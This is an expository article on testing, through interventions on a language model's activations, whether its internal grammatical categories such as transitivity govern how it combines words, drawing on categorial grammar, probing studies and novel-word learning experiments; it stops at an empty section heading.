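# Testing by intervention whether a language model's internal categories govern how it combines words

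## Categories, composition and what happens inside a language model

A grammatical category, such as noun or transitive verb, is a class of expressions that can combine with the same things. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text without anyone giving them a list of categories, yet the numbers they compute while processing a sentence contain a lot of information about which words are nouns and which are verbs. To find out whether a model uses that information when it combines words, researchers intervene with tools from the study of neural networks. They change the information while the model is running, then check whether the model combines words differently and in the way a grammar from linguistics predicts.

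### Categories and types

The working definition of a category goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris. In 1946, according to *A Program for Eliminating Syntactic Categories* (Elbourne, 2024), he grouped together expressions that speakers can substitute for one another without making a sentence ungrammatical. A few gaps are enough to separate "dog", "arrive" and "reject". "Dog" fits in "The ___ was asleep", "arrive" in "They will ___", and "reject" in "They will ___ the offer". "They will arrive the offer" is ungrammatical, and "They will reject" sounds incomplete. "Sofa" fits wherever "dog" does, since "The sofa was asleep" is absurd but grammatical. The difference between absurd and ungrammatical sentences matters for language models because both are rare in their training text.

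On this view, grammatical rules apply to a class of words, regardless of the particular word. Kim and Smolensky illustrate this with an invented noun in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*. Someone who hears "I saw a blick" can immediately say "We like the blick" or "The blick jumped", even though these sentences share only the word "blick" with the first. In the theory Steedman and Baldridge set out in *Combinatory Categorial Grammar*, it is a founding principle that whether a rule applies depends entirely on the categories of the expressions it joins.

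Such theories write each category as a formula, or type, that states what an expression takes as input and what results. Some types take no input: S for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase such as "Mary" or "the girl", N for a bare noun such as "girl". The others contain slashes. An expression of type X/Y combines with a Y on its right to give an X, and an expression of type X\Y combines with a Y on its left to give an X. Linguists call this step function application, since the expression with the slash works as a function and its neighbour as the input. (A rival notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Typelogical Grammar* follows, puts the input under the slash, so that S\NP becomes np\s.)

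An intransitive verb such as "arrived" needs only a subject on its left to make a sentence, so its type is S\NP. A transitive verb such as "rejected" needs an object first, and its type is (S\NP)/NP. "Mary rejected Bill" then comes out as a sentence in two steps:

1. "rejected" + "Bill": (S\NP)/NP followed by NP gives S\NP.
2. "Mary" + "rejected Bill": NP followed by S\NP gives S.

"Mary arrived Bill" can't be combined into a sentence. "Mary" and "arrived" already make an S, and "Bill" is an NP. Neither category has a slash, so no rule can join them.

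Composition means building a phrase's structure or meaning from its parts and how they are joined. The meaning is built in parallel with the structure. Semanticists write e for an individual, t for a truth value, and an arrow for a function from one to the other.

| Expression | Categorial notation | Function type |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary", "Bill" | NP | e |
| "arrived" | S\NP | e → t |
| "rejected" | (S\NP)/NP | e → (e → t) |
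| "rejected Bill" | S\NP | e → t |
| "dog" | N | e → t |
| "the" | NP/N | (e → t) → e |
| "Mary rejected Bill" | S | t |

Applying "rejected" to "Bill" uses up one e and leaves e → t. Applying the result to "Mary" leaves t, the type a sentence should have. "Mary arrived Bill" leaves a t and an e, which can't combine because neither is a function. The table also shows that a transitive verb that has taken its object has exactly the same type as an intransitive verb, a point Steedman and Baldridge stress. So "rejected Bill" should behave like the single word "arrived" in the rest of the derivation, a prediction about composition that would not follow from a list of parts of speech.

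The two notations do not make the same distinctions, though. Function types drop word order, because both slashes turn into the same arrow. They also give "dog" and "arrived" the same type, e → t, so a grammar with only function types would accept "the arrived" as a well-formed phrase. Elbourne wants to replace syntactic categories with meaning types, so he cannot let nouns and intransitive verbs share a type as they do in the simple semantics above. If a model treats "dog" and "arrived" differently, it is responding to a finer distinction than e → t, and that evidence bears on the categorial notation or on some richer theory of meaning.

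The number of categories depends on how finely one distinguishes them. Kogkalidis and Moortgat (2022), in *Geometry-Aware Supertagging with Heterogeneous Dynamic Convolutions*, count 1,323 in CCGbank, a collection of English newspaper sentences with categorial analyses. Prange, Schneider and Srikumar (2020), in *Supertagging the Long Tail with Tree-Structured Decoding of Complex Categories*, report that two thirds of the categories occur fewer than ten times in the training portion, and that these rare categories cover only 0.2 percent of the words in the test portion. An experiment on nouns and verbs, or on transitives and intransitives, therefore samples the more common and simpler categories.

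Real words also don't always behave as a single type predicts. "Walk" is both a noun and a verb. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 78 word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb in 706,323 words of annotated English. Categorial grammars handle this by listing several types for one word. "Eat" can appear with or without an object, so an experimenter can learn little from "They ate". In coercion, the context forces a reading that the expression's own type does not supply. "Begin" seems to call for an activity, yet "Mary began the book" is acceptable, and listeners infer that she began reading or writing it.

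Expressions can also fit the same positions but differ in semantic type. Bumford and Charlow (2024) point out in *Effect-driven interpretation* that "Jupiter" and "every planet" fit the same positions, but "every planet" cannot have type e because it doesn't refer to a single thing. They compare natural languages to weakly typed computer programs, whose types give some information about the value a program computes but omit much else that happens during the computation. A model that sometimes allows a transitive verb without an object may therefore be modelling English correctly. Tests are cleaner with verbs like "arrive" and "reject", which have fairly strict rules about taking an object, and they have to measure shifts in degree rather than all-or-nothing changes.

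### Layers, activations and interventions

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write a longer passage, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Anyone who wants to inspect such a word inside the model therefore has to choose one of its tokens, and Houghton and colleagues choose the last.

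A language model outputs a set of probabilities for what comes next, not a yes-or-no judgement on whether words can combine. After "They will reject", a model of English should put much of its probability on words that can open an object, such as "the", and little on a full stop. After "They will arrive", the full stop should be much more probable and "the" much less. These comparisons take the place of the grammaticality judgements that a linguist would ask a speaker for.

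Nearly all current models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one word position is an activation. Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, while a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. As *Weight Patching* (2026) lays out the arithmetic, both add their output to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to the vector z:

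z′ = z + attention(z), and then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′).

The running total at a position is called its residual stream. Because layers only add to it, information that an early layer writes there, such as "this word is a verb", can stay available until a later layer uses it, unless another layer first writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at every position into scores over the vocabulary.

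Attention in these models runs only backwards: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. This limits what there is to find. In "The committee rejected the plan", the activation at "rejected" cannot contain anything about "the plan". What it can contain is the information that an object is due. (BERT, an older model that fills in masked words and appears in much of the research on grammar, has no such restriction and draws on both sides.)

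In an intervention, the researcher runs the model up to some layer, overwrites the activation at some position, and lets the remaining layers continue from the altered vector. The text and the model's learned weights stay the same. The new vector might be the old one with certain information deleted, or it might come from another sentence. The change can affect only the later layers, and only at that position and the ones after it.

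Lincroft and colleagues, who built a browser tool for such experiments, give an example about cities. In the first run, the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Researchers often call the first sentence the source and the second the base. The third run repeats the second, except that the researcher inserts an activation from the first run at one layer. Inserting the layer 20 activation from the word "Tower" changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

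Lincroft and colleagues also read the same activation directly, by listing the tokens closest to it. "France" came first and "Paris" third. Reading the vector alone would suggest that it represents the country, but in the Colosseum sentence it made the model name the city. If the answer had stayed "Rome", the result would have shown only that this particular vector did not carry the information that distinguishes the two sentences. That information might well have been at another layer or position, or at several at once.

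### Decodable, used, governing

With this in hand one can say three things about a category in a model, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest is that the category is decodable: a classifier can recover it from the activations. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Houghton and colleagues supply a recent and rather detailed case. For each of their 78 noun-or-verb forms they averaged the activations over its uses as a noun and, separately, over its uses as a verb, and then split each average M for a word i in class c into parts:

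M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the overall mean, α is what the noun and verb uses of "walk" share, β is what verbs share with each other, and γ is the remainder specific to "walk" as a verb. Across six models, α made up 66 to 85 percent of this structure, β 4 to 8 percent and γ 10 to 25 percent. γ was almost absent before the first layer and grew with depth. Houghton and colleagues then removed α and the shared class direction and used a probe to tell noun uses from verb uses of the same word. The probe was right 94 percent of the time in the largest Pythia model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

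The activations therefore carry category information in two forms, one common to all verbs and one specific to each verb. Some of the verb-specific form may be a by-product of the network itself. When the same team trained small nonlinear networks on an artificial language in which word and class effects add up, 45 percent of the runs still showed a detectable remainder, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. The experiment also only reads activations and does not change them. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) gives two reasons why this cannot establish that a model encodes and uses a category. The model may not use the information that a probe finds, and a powerful probe may infer the category from other cues even if the model has not encoded it.

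The second claim is that the model uses the category, meaning that changing this information in the activations changes the model's output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a similar criterion from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information to perform the task at hand.

*Representation in large language models* also raises the objection that if the definition of representing mentions a task, each finding holds only for that task and explains less. This worry is fair for categories, since a model might use the difference between "arrive" and "reject" to place full stops and ignore it everywhere else. A test of whether the model uses a category is also easy to pass, because an edit that garbles the activation and makes the model worse at everything changes the output too.

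The third claim is that the category governs composition. For this to hold, changing a word's category must change which combinations the model accepts, in the direction the grammar predicts, and must do so for any word in the category. Suppose a researcher alters the activation at "arrive" in "They will arrive" so that it carries the category of a transitive verb. The probability of "the" coming next should rise, and that of a full stop should fall. Making "reject" intransitive should have the opposite effect. In both cases the verb should keep its meaning. The edit used on "arrive" should also work on "vanish" and "sneeze", and on a verb the model has only just encountered.

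Mistakes also count as evidence. Millière, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, holds that a system that represents a feature must also be able to misrepresent it. If a model wrongly classifies "walk" as a verb in "the long walk", and that category governs how it combines words, it should wrongly continue the phrase as if "walk" were a verb.

The requirement that the edit work for any word is the hardest to meet, and the figures from Houghton and colleagues suggest why. Part of the difference between the noun "walk" and the verb "walk" is specific to that word. A researcher who finds a change that turns one into the other may have found the category or only this word-specific part, and has to test the change on other words to know which.

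## Deciding in advance which results would count

If a researcher edits the activation at "rejected" and the model's next-word probabilities change, that alone doesn't show that the verb's category governs what it combines with, because several other explanations also predict a change. Before running the edit, the researcher needs to write down a result that the category hypothesis predicts and the other explanations do not.

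### Four rival explanations

The model may encode the category without using it, which is Millière's worry about probes. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that a flexible probe with enough training data can memorise arbitrary labels, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. If transitivity is decodable but unused, an edit that changes only transitivity will not change the output.

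The edit may instead raise or lower the probability of certain next words regardless of context. For example, strictly transitive verbs seldom come directly before a comma, so a direction in activation space that separates them from intransitive verbs might only make commas more or less likely. In some sentences, moving the activation along that direction would then change the output just as a grammar predicts, even though nothing in the model tracks grammatical objects.

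Memorized word pairs could also produce a convincing result. If "rejected the bill" appears many times in a model's training data and "arrived the bill" never does, the model might store this as a fact about those words. An edit could then replace one verb's stored partners with another's. This would look like a change of category until researchers tested the edit on a verb or noun they had not used to build it.

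The edit may instead disrupt the model's processing of the whole sentence. If it pushes the activation far from anything the model normally computes, the later layers may behave oddly, and the model may stop treating "rejected" as transitive for that reason alone.

### Harding's conditions and what governance adds

Some of these rivals are familiar from a wider debate about what it takes for a network to represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions and attaches a test to each:

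1. Information: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict the property from activations outside its training set.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task. The test is an edit that makes probes less certain about the property while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output should then get worse "in an expected way".
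3. Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property. The test is an edit that moves the probes towards the true answer on an input the system handles badly. The output should then improve.

The probes in these tests stand in for the model's later layers. Nobody can directly see how those layers use an activation, so Harding asks that an edit affect every successful probe that could plausibly resemble them.

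The phrase "in an expected way" matters because an edit can change a model's output without removing the information it was meant to remove. Harding takes an example from an anonymous referee, in which a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If an edit removes the information about singular and plural, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives 99 percent to "was" and 1 percent to "were", its output has changed, but it still uses the information that the subject is singular.

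To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, editing the representation to mark "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. *Representation in large language models* accepts close relatives of the first two conditions but rejects the third because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The dispute makes little difference to an experimenter, who can run the "waltzes" test under either view.

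Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks rather than a full definition, and a category could meet them all without governing composition. The use condition requires only that an intervention make the model's output worse, but if the category governs composition, the output should change in a particular way, so that a verb made intransitive behaves like other intransitive verbs. Harding's framework can test for this because it includes edits that push the probes towards any chosen label.

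If transitivity governs how the model combines words, the effect of editing it must also depend on the category of the phrase after the verb. A noun phrase there should change the effect, but "yesterday" should not, because "After the politician rejected yesterday" still lacks an object. The effect should extend to new words and be small wherever transitivity is irrelevant. Harding similarly argues that if the output changes on an input where the property could not matter, the edit has probably disturbed something else. Random edits that move the activation the same distance provide a baseline for such side effects.

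### A worked example

The verbs "rejected" and "arrived" come from *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024), a study of garden-path sentences, which invite a wrong first reading. Each verb follows "After the politician", with or without "the bill" after it, and the question is whether a comma can then close the clause. The score is the log-odds of a comma, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the next token is a comma divided by the probability that it is anything else. A score of 0 means a comma is as likely as not, −4 means its probability is about 2 percent, and +3 means about 95 percent.

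| Opening (invented scores) | Without "the bill" | With "the bill" |
|---|---|---|
| "After the politician rejected" | −4 | +3 |
| "After the politician arrived" | +2 | −3 |

A real model would rarely give a comma such a high probability, because "After the politician rejected the bill" can also continue with "in March". But the signs follow from the types. A comma can close the clause only when the words after "After" form a complete S. "Rejected" is (S\NP)/NP and still needs an object, so the comma can come only after "the bill". "Arrived" is S\NP and completes the clause without an object. If "the bill" follows "arrived", it must be the subject of the next clause, and a comma after it would separate it from its verb.

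Adding "the bill" therefore raises the score by 7 after "rejected" and lowers it by 5 after "arrived". The difference between these two effects is called the interaction:

[3 − (−4)] − [−3 − 2] = 7 − (−5) = 12.

A general tendency towards commas would add the same amount to all four scores, so the subtraction would remove it. The subtraction would also remove a tendency towards commas after one of the verbs, or after "bill". The result measures how much the effect of the noun phrase depends on the verb.

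Now the researcher edits the activation at "rejected" so that it carries the intransitive category, while the text still reads "rejected". If the category governs how the model combines words, the first row should come to resemble the second. The score without "the bill" should rise from −4 to about +2, and the score with it should fall from +3 to about −3. If the category is only a comma cue, the edit should shift both scores in the same direction. Lowering both by 6 would give −10 and −3, and a researcher who had tested only sentences with "the bill" would mistake the −3 for evidence of governance. Raising both by 6 would give +2 and +9, and the +2 would mislead a researcher who had tested only sentences without "the bill".

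This risk arises in *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), which assembles 29 grammatical tasks for comparing methods of intervention. Its transitivity task swaps information between "As the criminal slept the woman" and "As the criminal shot the woman", and compares "was" with "for" as the next word. Both sentences contain the noun phrase, so the task covers only one column of the table. An edit that made "was" more likely after any noun phrase could do well on it.

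The two-by-two arrangement is an ordinary factorial design, but not an agreed standard for testing edits to categories. Researchers have already used similar designs on unedited models. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) wrote 32 items like "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". They varied the verb ("scratched" or "struggled") and whether a comma followed it, and measured surprisal at "took off". Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, in bits.

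All four of Futrell and colleagues' models assigned a lower probability to "took off" when the comma was missing. This effect was significantly smaller after intransitive verbs in only two of the models, which were trained on about 90 million and 800 million tokens. The other two were trained on about one million. If the researchers had looked only at the overall effect of the comma, all four models would have appeared to pass.

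However, a single interaction score can hide the fact that the effect comes mostly or entirely from one verb. An interaction of 12 could consist of a rise of 12 after "rejected" and no change after "arrived". For this reason, Wilcox, Levy and Futrell stopped adding such effects together in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019), which studied questions with missing objects.

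Another experiment in the same paper shows how it can happen. It compared "The diamond that the thief stole glittered" with a version that reversed the two verbs. The models assigned a higher probability to the correct order overall, but most of the difference came at the second verb. After "The diamond that the thief", they assigned about the same probability to "stole" and "glittered".

Requiring several inequalities to hold at once guards against this. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) did so in most of the 34 sets of test sentences in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. In their transitivity test, the sentence with a transitive verb and no comma must be harder than both the version with a comma and the version with an intransitive verb. The comma must also help more after the transitive verb than after the intransitive one. A model that ordered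 its scores at random would satisfy a single inequality half the time. For another test with the same three-part form, Hu and colleagues put the chance of passing by luck below 25 percent.

### Matching results to explanations

The table below applies the same approach to the edit at "rejected". The scores start at −4 without the noun phrase and +3 with it. All the numbers are again invented.

| Without "the bill" | With "the bill" | What else happens | Explanation favoured |
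|---|---|---|---|
| about +2 | about −3 | Same result for new verbs and nouns, little change elsewhere | The category governs composition |
| about +2 | about −3 | Works only for the words used to build the edit | Memory for particular pairs |
| −10 | −3 | Commas become rarer in unrelated sentences | Comma cue |
| +2 | +9 | Commas become more common in unrelated sentences | Comma cue |
| about −1 | about −1 | Unrelated predictions get worse | General damage |
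| about −1 | about −1 | Unrelated predictions stay the same | The model uses the category, but the edit erased it without replacing it |
| −4 | +3 | Probes now read the verb as intransitive | Decodable but unused, or the model has another copy |
| +2 | +3 | The edit was in a late layer | The edit came too late to affect the prediction after "bill" |

Damage is easier to confuse with governance than a comma cue is. If the model loses information about the verb, both scores move towards the score it gives a comma in an average sentence, here −1. One score then rises and the other falls, as governance also predicts. But damage makes the two scores converge, while a change of category makes them swap values.

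A weak edit to the category might also make the scores meet without crossing, so it helps to repeat the test with stronger edits. If the category governs how the model combines words, the scores should then cross. If they stay together while the model's other predictions get worse, damage to the model is the better explanation.

The layer matters because the model predicts the comma from a different position in each case. Without "the bill", it predicts the comma from the verb's position, so an edit in any layer can affect the result. With "the bill", it predicts the comma from "bill", which the edit can reach only through attention in a later layer. If attention has already copied the verb's category to "bill", a late edit changes −4 but not +3, even in a model whose categories do govern composition. A fair test is whether the same edit, made at a single layer, can pass both columns.

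Real edits may also be mixtures. Suppose the scores come out at −1 and −6. Both are 3 lower than governance predicts, which suggests a comma cue on top of a change of category. The average shift of the two scores and the effect of adding "the bill" help to separate these. Here the average has fallen by 3, and the effect of the noun phrase has gone from +7 to −5, the same as for "arrived", whereas a comma cue alone would have left that effect at +7.

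An unchanged output is the hardest result to interpret. The model may not use the category, the edit may have changed too little of it, or the model may have read it from another position. Before treating this result as evidence that the category doesn't govern how the model combines words, the researcher should confirm that the category changed, using a probe that played no part in building the edit.

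### Choosing sentences, scores and a test set

The two sentences in a pair should differ only in the verb, and one verb should require an object while the other can't take one. Hanna and Mueller started from "signed", which can do without an object, and replaced it with "rejected" and "arrived" to force one reading or the other. Matching the verbs for frequency, tense and number of tokens also helps. The noun after the verb should suit the transitive verb, because a model might give "After the politician rejected the cloud" a low score for its odd meaning rather than its grammar.

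Results can vary widely even among carefully constructed pairs. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested a language model on 15 pairs such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched". The transitive verb made the later word more surprising in 10 of the 15, with a median difference of 3.1 bits. The difference was more than 9 bits for "sneezed" and "visited", but about 2 bits in the opposite direction for "slept" and "ignored", so one or two hand-picked pairs could have supported either conclusion.

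The study also shows why it matters to state the prediction first. It calls this result a reversed garden path, on the assumption that human readers stumble over the intransitive version. Futrell and colleagues predicted more difficulty after transitive verbs, so the same result would confirm their prediction.

The unedited model has to pass the test before anyone edits it. On the transitivity task of Arora and colleagues, where guessing gives 50 percent, a model with 14 million parameters scored 46 percent and one with 6.9 billion scored 81 percent. We could learn little from editing the small model, since its behaviour showed no sign of the distinction. The unedited scores are also the targets for the edits. If the unedited model gives "After the politician arrived the bill" a comma score of −1, a successful edit to "rejected" should produce about −1, even if an ideal speaker of English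 would score it differently.

The test is harder to pass by memory when more words separate the verb from the comma. "Rejected the bill" and a comma are only four tokens, so a program that counts five-word sequences could learn them. Hu and colleagues designed most of their tests so that such programs could not beat chance, and in some they inserted extra material before the word they measured. Here, changing "the bill" to "the bill on local taxes" would add that distance.

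In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) used a program that counts five-word sequences as a baseline. Their design crossed "what" or "that" with a present or missing object, as in "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise". The interaction between these two factors was exactly zero for the program. For the neural networks, *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) gives about 4 bits as typical in simple sentences of this kind. That is about 2.8 in natural-log units, so an interaction of 12 in those units would be unusually large.

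The choice of score can create a false result. The comma cue lowered the log-odds from −4 and +3 to −10 and −3, so the effect of the noun phrase stayed at 7. Measured in probabilities, that effect shrank from 93 percentage points to 5, because the cue brought both probabilities close to zero. A researcher using raw probabilities might conclude that the edit had made the noun phrase matter less.

The relative probabilities of the other words can serve as a second measurement to check the first. If an edit only raises the score of the comma, those relative probabilities stay the same. If it makes the model treat "rejected" as intransitive, "the" should also become less probable relative to words like "in", which can follow a verb that needs no object. Single words are still a rough measure. Hanna and Mueller point out that the probability of "was" leaves out much of the probability a model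 gives to other continuations of the same reading, and that adding up all of those continuations would take too much computation.

The words used to fit an edit should not reappear in the test. Arora and colleagues fitted their edits on 400 examples and tested them on 100 others, with no sentence in both sets. But they generated the sentences by recombining parts of a template, so a new test sentence could contain a verb from the fitting set. To rule out memory for particular words, the researcher has to split the examples by verb, and preferably by noun as well. The number of verbs then matters more than the number of sentences, because a hundred sentences built from five verbs provide evidence about only five verbs. The researcher should also choose the layer and strength of the edit on the fitting set, since the best of many attempts on the test set will look good by luck.

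An edit flexible enough to produce whatever output its designer chooses can pass a test on new words. Arora and colleagues checked for this by fitting edits to arbitrary next words, "dog" and "give", in place of the grammatical ones. On the transitivity task in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, their most powerful method had an average effect of 5.37 on the log-odds, which fell to 2.04 after they subtracted its effect with the arbitrary words.

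## Checking that behaviour follows category for new words

Before an intervention, the unedited model must already show the behaviour being studied. For a category, the simplest check is a new word. After a text uses "blick" as a noun, the model should give "blick" a fairly high probability wherever English calls for a noun. A model that fails this check may still handle "rejected" and "arrived" correctly by tracking each verb separately, but it shows no category-level behaviour for an intervention to explain.

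The test needs invented words, because the model may have memorized where familiar ones occur. The researcher controls all the evidence the model gets about an invented word.

### Teaching BERT two new words

Several later studies adapt a test that Kim and Smolensky published in 2021. They modelled it on an experiment in which infants heard invented words in a few sentences, then listened to new sentences that respected or violated the word's category. Their version used BERT-large and had four steps:

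1. Pick two entries in BERT's vocabulary that its training never used. Their embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer, are still random. Call the two entries "blick" and "dax".
2. Freeze every other number in the model.
3. Train the two embeddings on one sentence each, such as "A blick needs two people" and "She dax at the group". The sentences have the same length, and the new word stands in the same position in both.
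4. Leave a gap in a new sentence, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", and compare the probabilities of "blick" and "dax" there. The model is right if the word of the fitting category comes out ahead.

Only the two embeddings change, so how BERT uses "blick" in other contexts depends on what it had already learned about English. Each pair of categories had 400 test contexts, half of which were used to decide when to stop training. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

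| Categories of the two new words | Accuracy (%) | Where the first category fits | Where the second fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88.1 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Noun, adjective | 83.1 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Noun, adverb | 67.3 | 63.0 | 71.6 |
| Verb, adjective | 87.3 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Verb, adverb | 78.7 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
| Adjective, adverb | 71.2 | 60.6 | 81.8 |

The last two columns show whether the model gives one new word the higher probability in every context. If it did, it would score 100 percent in one column and 0 in the other. The bottom row shows a weaker form of this bias, as the model too often gives the adverb the higher probability.

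On average, BERT took 51 passes over the two sentences to learn what an English speaker often learns in one. Each row is based on a single pair of training sentences, so the low score for nouns and adverbs might reflect an unhelpful sentence rather than a weak distinction in BERT.

Kim and Smolensky say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for abstraction. Training might place the embedding of "blick" beside that of a known noun such as "dog", and BERT would then treat "blick" like "dog" without having a general category of nouns. They suggest checking whether a whole region of embeddings works as well as the single point that training finds.

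### Where the new words end up

Misra and Kim (2023) carried out that check in *Abstraction via exemplars?*. They reduced BERT's embeddings to a two-dimensional map, plotted 500 unambiguous words from each category on it, and repeated the training. The new nouns moved towards the known nouns and the new adjectives towards the known adjectives, regardless of where they started.

They then ran the same test without training the embeddings. They drew 20 random points per category from the parts of the map where its known members lie and converted them back into full embeddings. Accuracy ranged from 70 percent for verbs and adjectives to 93 percent for adjectives and adverbs. For nouns and adverbs it was 89 percent, about 22 points higher than with the trained embeddings. So BERT does separate nouns from adverbs, and the low score in the table probably came from how the new words were taught.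 Because the test used 20 random points per category, its results are also unlikely to depend on closeness to a single known word.

In all these experiments, the words around the gap in the training sentence reveal the category, such as "a" before a noun. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed that cue and tested a finer distinction, singular versus plural. They taught new nouns to two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text. One noun of each pair came with pictures of a single invented creature and the other with pictures of several, under identical captions such as "Look at the wug". As in the BERT experiments, only the new embeddings could change, and the models had no access to the spelling, so a final "s" could not mark the plural for them.

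The test was whether the models predicted the verb form that agreed with the new noun, as in "The tiny wug jumps". This tests more than filling a gap does, because the new word has to affect another word. Both models stayed above chance even with three nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb, though they did worse than with real nouns. The new nouns' embeddings had again moved towards those of known singulars and plurals, and in the smaller model they moved further than embeddings trained on text that revealed the number. Edits that the researchers had fitted on real nouns also worked on the new ones.

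### When no known word is similar enough

A language model can use a new noun correctly if the noun's embedding becomes similar to those of familiar nouns. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) tests what happens when this is prevented, though its first experiment still allows it. In that experiment, BERT and two related models learned "thax" as the thing sprayed and "gorx" as the thing sprayed upon, from 12 sentences with one verb in one construction. The models then placed both words correctly in most of 5,616 sentences covering 78 constructions, including passives and questions. The embedding of "thax" had come to resemble those of mass nouns, and the embedding of "gorx" those of count nouns.

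The second experiment introduced a verb, "blork", with arbitrary preferences. Six nouns appeared only as its subject and six others only as its object. The researchers chose nouns with no prior leaning toward either role. No existing verb has such preferences, so the model could not rely on resemblance to a known verb. A person who hears "I just blorked the mushroom!" would presumably accept "The mushroom was just blorked!", because the passive works the same way for nearly every transitive verb.

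The models did not make this step reliably. They did fairly well on active sentences with the usual word order, but most scored below chance on passives. They tended to keep the subject nouns before the verb and the object nouns after it, as though only linear order counted. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have treated "blork" like the English verbs that have no passive, such as "cost" (we don't say "Five dollars are cost by five tickets"). The models' predictions for the two verbs looked much alike. The researchers also had to unfreeze the whole model before it could learn the verb's preferences, so the two experiments differ in more than the kind of word.

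Categories rule combinations out as well as in, and newer and larger models also have trouble with ruling them out. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on invented words. In one task, four sentences established that a "glempkit" was a container. One option was then "Then he sipped the glempkit", which requires a shift from the container to its contents. The alternative required the opposite shift, treating a substance as a container. Two human annotators chose the container-to-contents shift 94 percent of the time, Qwen3-32B 85 percent and GPT-5.4 75 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 53 percent, was close to guessing.

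Another task concerned adjectives like "asleep", which sound odd before a noun ("the asleep cat"). In earlier research, people extended this restriction to invented adjectives of the same form, saying the equivalent of "the cat that was asneld" rather than "the asneld cat". Even the largest models that Bonial and colleagues tested did not extend it. The comparison is imperfect because the human data came from what people said, while the model data came mostly from choices between two options. Still, a researcher who tests only whether a model accepts a new word where it belongs will miss this failure.

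### Learning a category from context

A current model can also learn a new word from its context, without changing its weights. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, gave Kim and Smolensky's sentences to Llama-3 8B in context. The model read one sentence that used the new word as a noun or, separately, one that used it as a verb, and the researchers compared the probability the model gave the test sentence after each.

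Llama's accuracy averaged 64 percent over the six pairs. For nouns and verbs, it was right on 99 percent of the sentences that needed a verb but only 43 percent of those that needed a noun, so it tended to favour the verb example whatever sentence followed. The team then gave the model practice in learning words. It read sets of five sentences in which a placeholder replaced the same word, and learned to predict each sentence from the ones before it. Its average accuracy rose to 83 percent, and its accuracy on the noun sentences rose to 75 percent. This practice changed only the embeddings of the placeholder and of a separator between sentences, so Llama must already have had most of the ability, and the original format, with "dax" as the new word, had partly hidden it.

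The same study shows that such a test can easily measure something other than what was intended. In a different task, Llama matched a sentence to one of four new words with 78 percent accuracy. When the researchers deleted the new words and left only the surrounding text, it still reached 70 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Topic alone therefore accounted for most of its accuracy. Kim and Smolensky's test avoids this problem because its training and test sentences are about unrelated topics.

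Results from BERT-style models suggest that the ability to infer a word's category from context can disappear during training. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) inserted random embeddings into both gaps of "The ___ is ___" and used a probe to tell the noun from the adjective. The probe's accuracy rose early in training, then fell to chance. Over the same period, the models came to treat "happy" in "The happy is dog" as an adjective because of the word itself, even though it is in the noun's position.

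Kim and Smolensky got a fully trained BERT to succeed because their procedure wrote the category into the new word's embedding. A random embedding contains no category, so the model has to infer it from the sentence. However, the probe was trained on real words, so it may misclassify the activations that random embeddings produce. Anand and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a small artificial task that scored predictions directly, and they preserved the ability there by resetting the embeddings during training. A model that fails with a random embedding may therefore pass with a trained one, and a researcher should test both before concluding that the model has no category-level behaviour.

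### Does the class or the word come first in training?

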